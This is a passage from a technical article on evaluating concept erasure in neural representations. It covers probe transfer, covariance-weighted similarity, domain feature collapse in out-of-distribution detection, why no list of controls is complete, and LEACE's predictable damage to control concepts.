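Erasing type E removes every term whose set contains E. The researchers fitted this model to the measured AUROCs, with a penalty that favours few subspaces. The fit assigned the most capacity to subspaces shared by three to six datasets, and less to a direction shared by all datasets or to directions specific to one dataset.

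The paper's claim that this result mathematically validates the hypothesis is too strong, because the fit assumes that probes transfer by relying on shared subspaces and only estimates which ones. A failed transfer also does not prove that a shared direction is gone, because the new probe may have learned a different direction. The paper makes the same point about the unedited model, where a probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on all of them even though many individual probes did not transfer. The uneven failures are solid evidence that erasure changed how the types of truth relate to each other, but the sizes of the shared subspaces are much less certain.

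Comparing the weights of two probes is a poor substitute for testing transfer. The ordinary cosine similarity between probe directions explained only 56% of the variation in transfer performance. A version weighted by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data explained 98%:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B)).

This similarity measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Ordinary cosine similarity does worse because it weights all 8,192 coordinates equally, while the data vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions.

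Transfer is an especially useful test for photos and drawings. In the unedited VGG-16, a probe trained on photos to distinguish manmade from natural objects did not transfer to drawings. If erasing the medium has made the representations of photos and drawings more alike, this transfer should improve. If transfer gets worse in a network where it used to work, the edit has damaged structure that accuracy within each medium does not measure.

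### When a later task needs the domain

A representation can also fail at a task that nobody considered when evaluating it. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) studied an example that arises from training, without any erasure. Suppose a network trained to classify tissue in microscope images of the colon receives a chest X-ray by mistake. A detector should flag the X-ray as unfamiliar. Many detectors rely on the classifier's own representations or confidence.

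A network trained on a single domain does not need information about that domain to classify its training images. Every training image here is a colon image, so knowing this does not help distinguish one tissue from another. Yang and colleagues prove that, if domain features and category features are independent, a representation that keeps everything needed for the categories and is otherwise as compressed as possible contains no information about the domain. Real training does not compress representations this thoroughly, so the theorem describes an extreme case.

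They tested detectors on 11 single-domain collections, including satellite images, playing cards and yoga poses. The cleanest comparison is between the vision model DINOv2 before and after fine-tuning on the categories. Both times, the detector measured how far an image was from its nearest neighbours in the training data. The table gives the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, averaged over ten of the collections. Lower is better, and guessing would give 95%.

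| DINOv2 representations | New categories, same domain | Images from other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| After fine-tuning | 61.9% | 25.4% |

Fine-tuning made the detector better at detecting unfamiliar categories but much worse at detecting unfamiliar domains. Measuring category accuracy would not have revealed the decline.

The size of the loss depends on how the detector uses the representations. For a different network trained on the colon images, a detector based on the classifier's confidence had a false positive rate of 53.0%, averaged over eight other collections. (The paper's abstract gives 53% as the result for handwritten digits alone, but that result was 38.2%.) A detector that used distances between the same network's representations had a rate of 12.5%. The representations therefore still contained much of the domain information, but the confidence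 score used it poorly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not measure domain information directly.

To fix this, they keep two sets of representations, using the original DINOv2 vectors to check whether an image comes from the right domain and the fine-tuned ones to handle the categories. In the colon experiment, adding this filter to a detector called ReAct lowered its false positive rate on other domains from 61.2% to 0.7%, while the rate for new tissue types rose only from 39.0% to 40.6%. Someone who erases the medium to make a classifier more robust can likewise keep the unedited vectors for checking inputs. The hospital that releases edited radiographs can run such a check before release, but the recipients cannot.

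### Why no list of controls is complete

For any finite list of control concepts, an eraser can pass every test on the list while removing all other information. It replaces each representation with a code for the control probes' predictions on the original vector. New probes trained on these codes can do at least as well as the old ones. Forty binary controls carry at most 40 bits, so any two images with the same 40 predictions end up with identical representations. Avitan and colleagues accordingly note that surgicality covers only the control concepts they chose.

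Geometric tests have this problem too. If an edit preserved every distance between inputs, the edited vectors would be a shifted, rotated or mirrored copy of the originals and would still contain all the information, including the attribute. Since some loss is unavoidable, the evaluator can only ask whether the edit removed more than necessary and whether the missing information matters for the intended use.

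A list of controls would support a general conclusion if it were a random sample. If someone drew 40 properties at random from a large collection and found none damaged, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 7% of the properties in the collection were detectably damaged. But researchers test whatever properties already have labels, which are often the obvious ones, and there is no agreed collection of all the properties of a picture to draw from.

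The attributes that erasure is most likely to damage therefore make better controls. *SELECT* (2025), a paper on erasing concepts from image generators, found that collateral damage was concentrated among concepts close in meaning to the erased one. If someone erases the difference between photos and drawings, line thickness, shading and surface texture are more informative controls than whether the picture shows a dog.

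For LEACE and a two-valued attribute, the user can calculate the linear damage in advance. Let a be the covariance of the whitened representation with the attribute, and c its covariance with a control concept. Before erasure, a linear regression on the representation explains some share of the control's variance. LEACE reduces that share by the fraction

(a·c)² / (‖a‖² ‖c‖²),

which is the squared cosine of the angle between a and c. A cosine of 0.1 means a loss of 1% of the explained variance, and a cosine of 0.8 means a loss of 64%. With a large set of labels, the user can rank them by this number and examine the highest ones first. The formula is exact only on the data used to fit the eraser, and it does not cover nonlinear information or frozen classifiers.

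A good control must also be sensitive to damage. Its accuracy before erasure should be well above chance but not close to 100%, and it should drop after a deliberately harmful edit. Fan and colleagues effectively ran such a check when they deleted the direction of greatest variance and retrieval on the legal benchmarks collapsed. If a control's score doesn't change after such an edit, a stable score after LEACE isn't evidence that other structure survived.

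The rest of the list should depend on the intended use. Someone who wants to search drawings by pose should test pose within photos, within drawings, and with a probe trained on one and tested on the other. A researcher who will put the edited vectors back into a network should also measure how the later layers behave. If the vectors will go to people whose plans are unknown, no set of controls covers every use, so it is most helpful to publish a list of what was tested, with the loss on each item.
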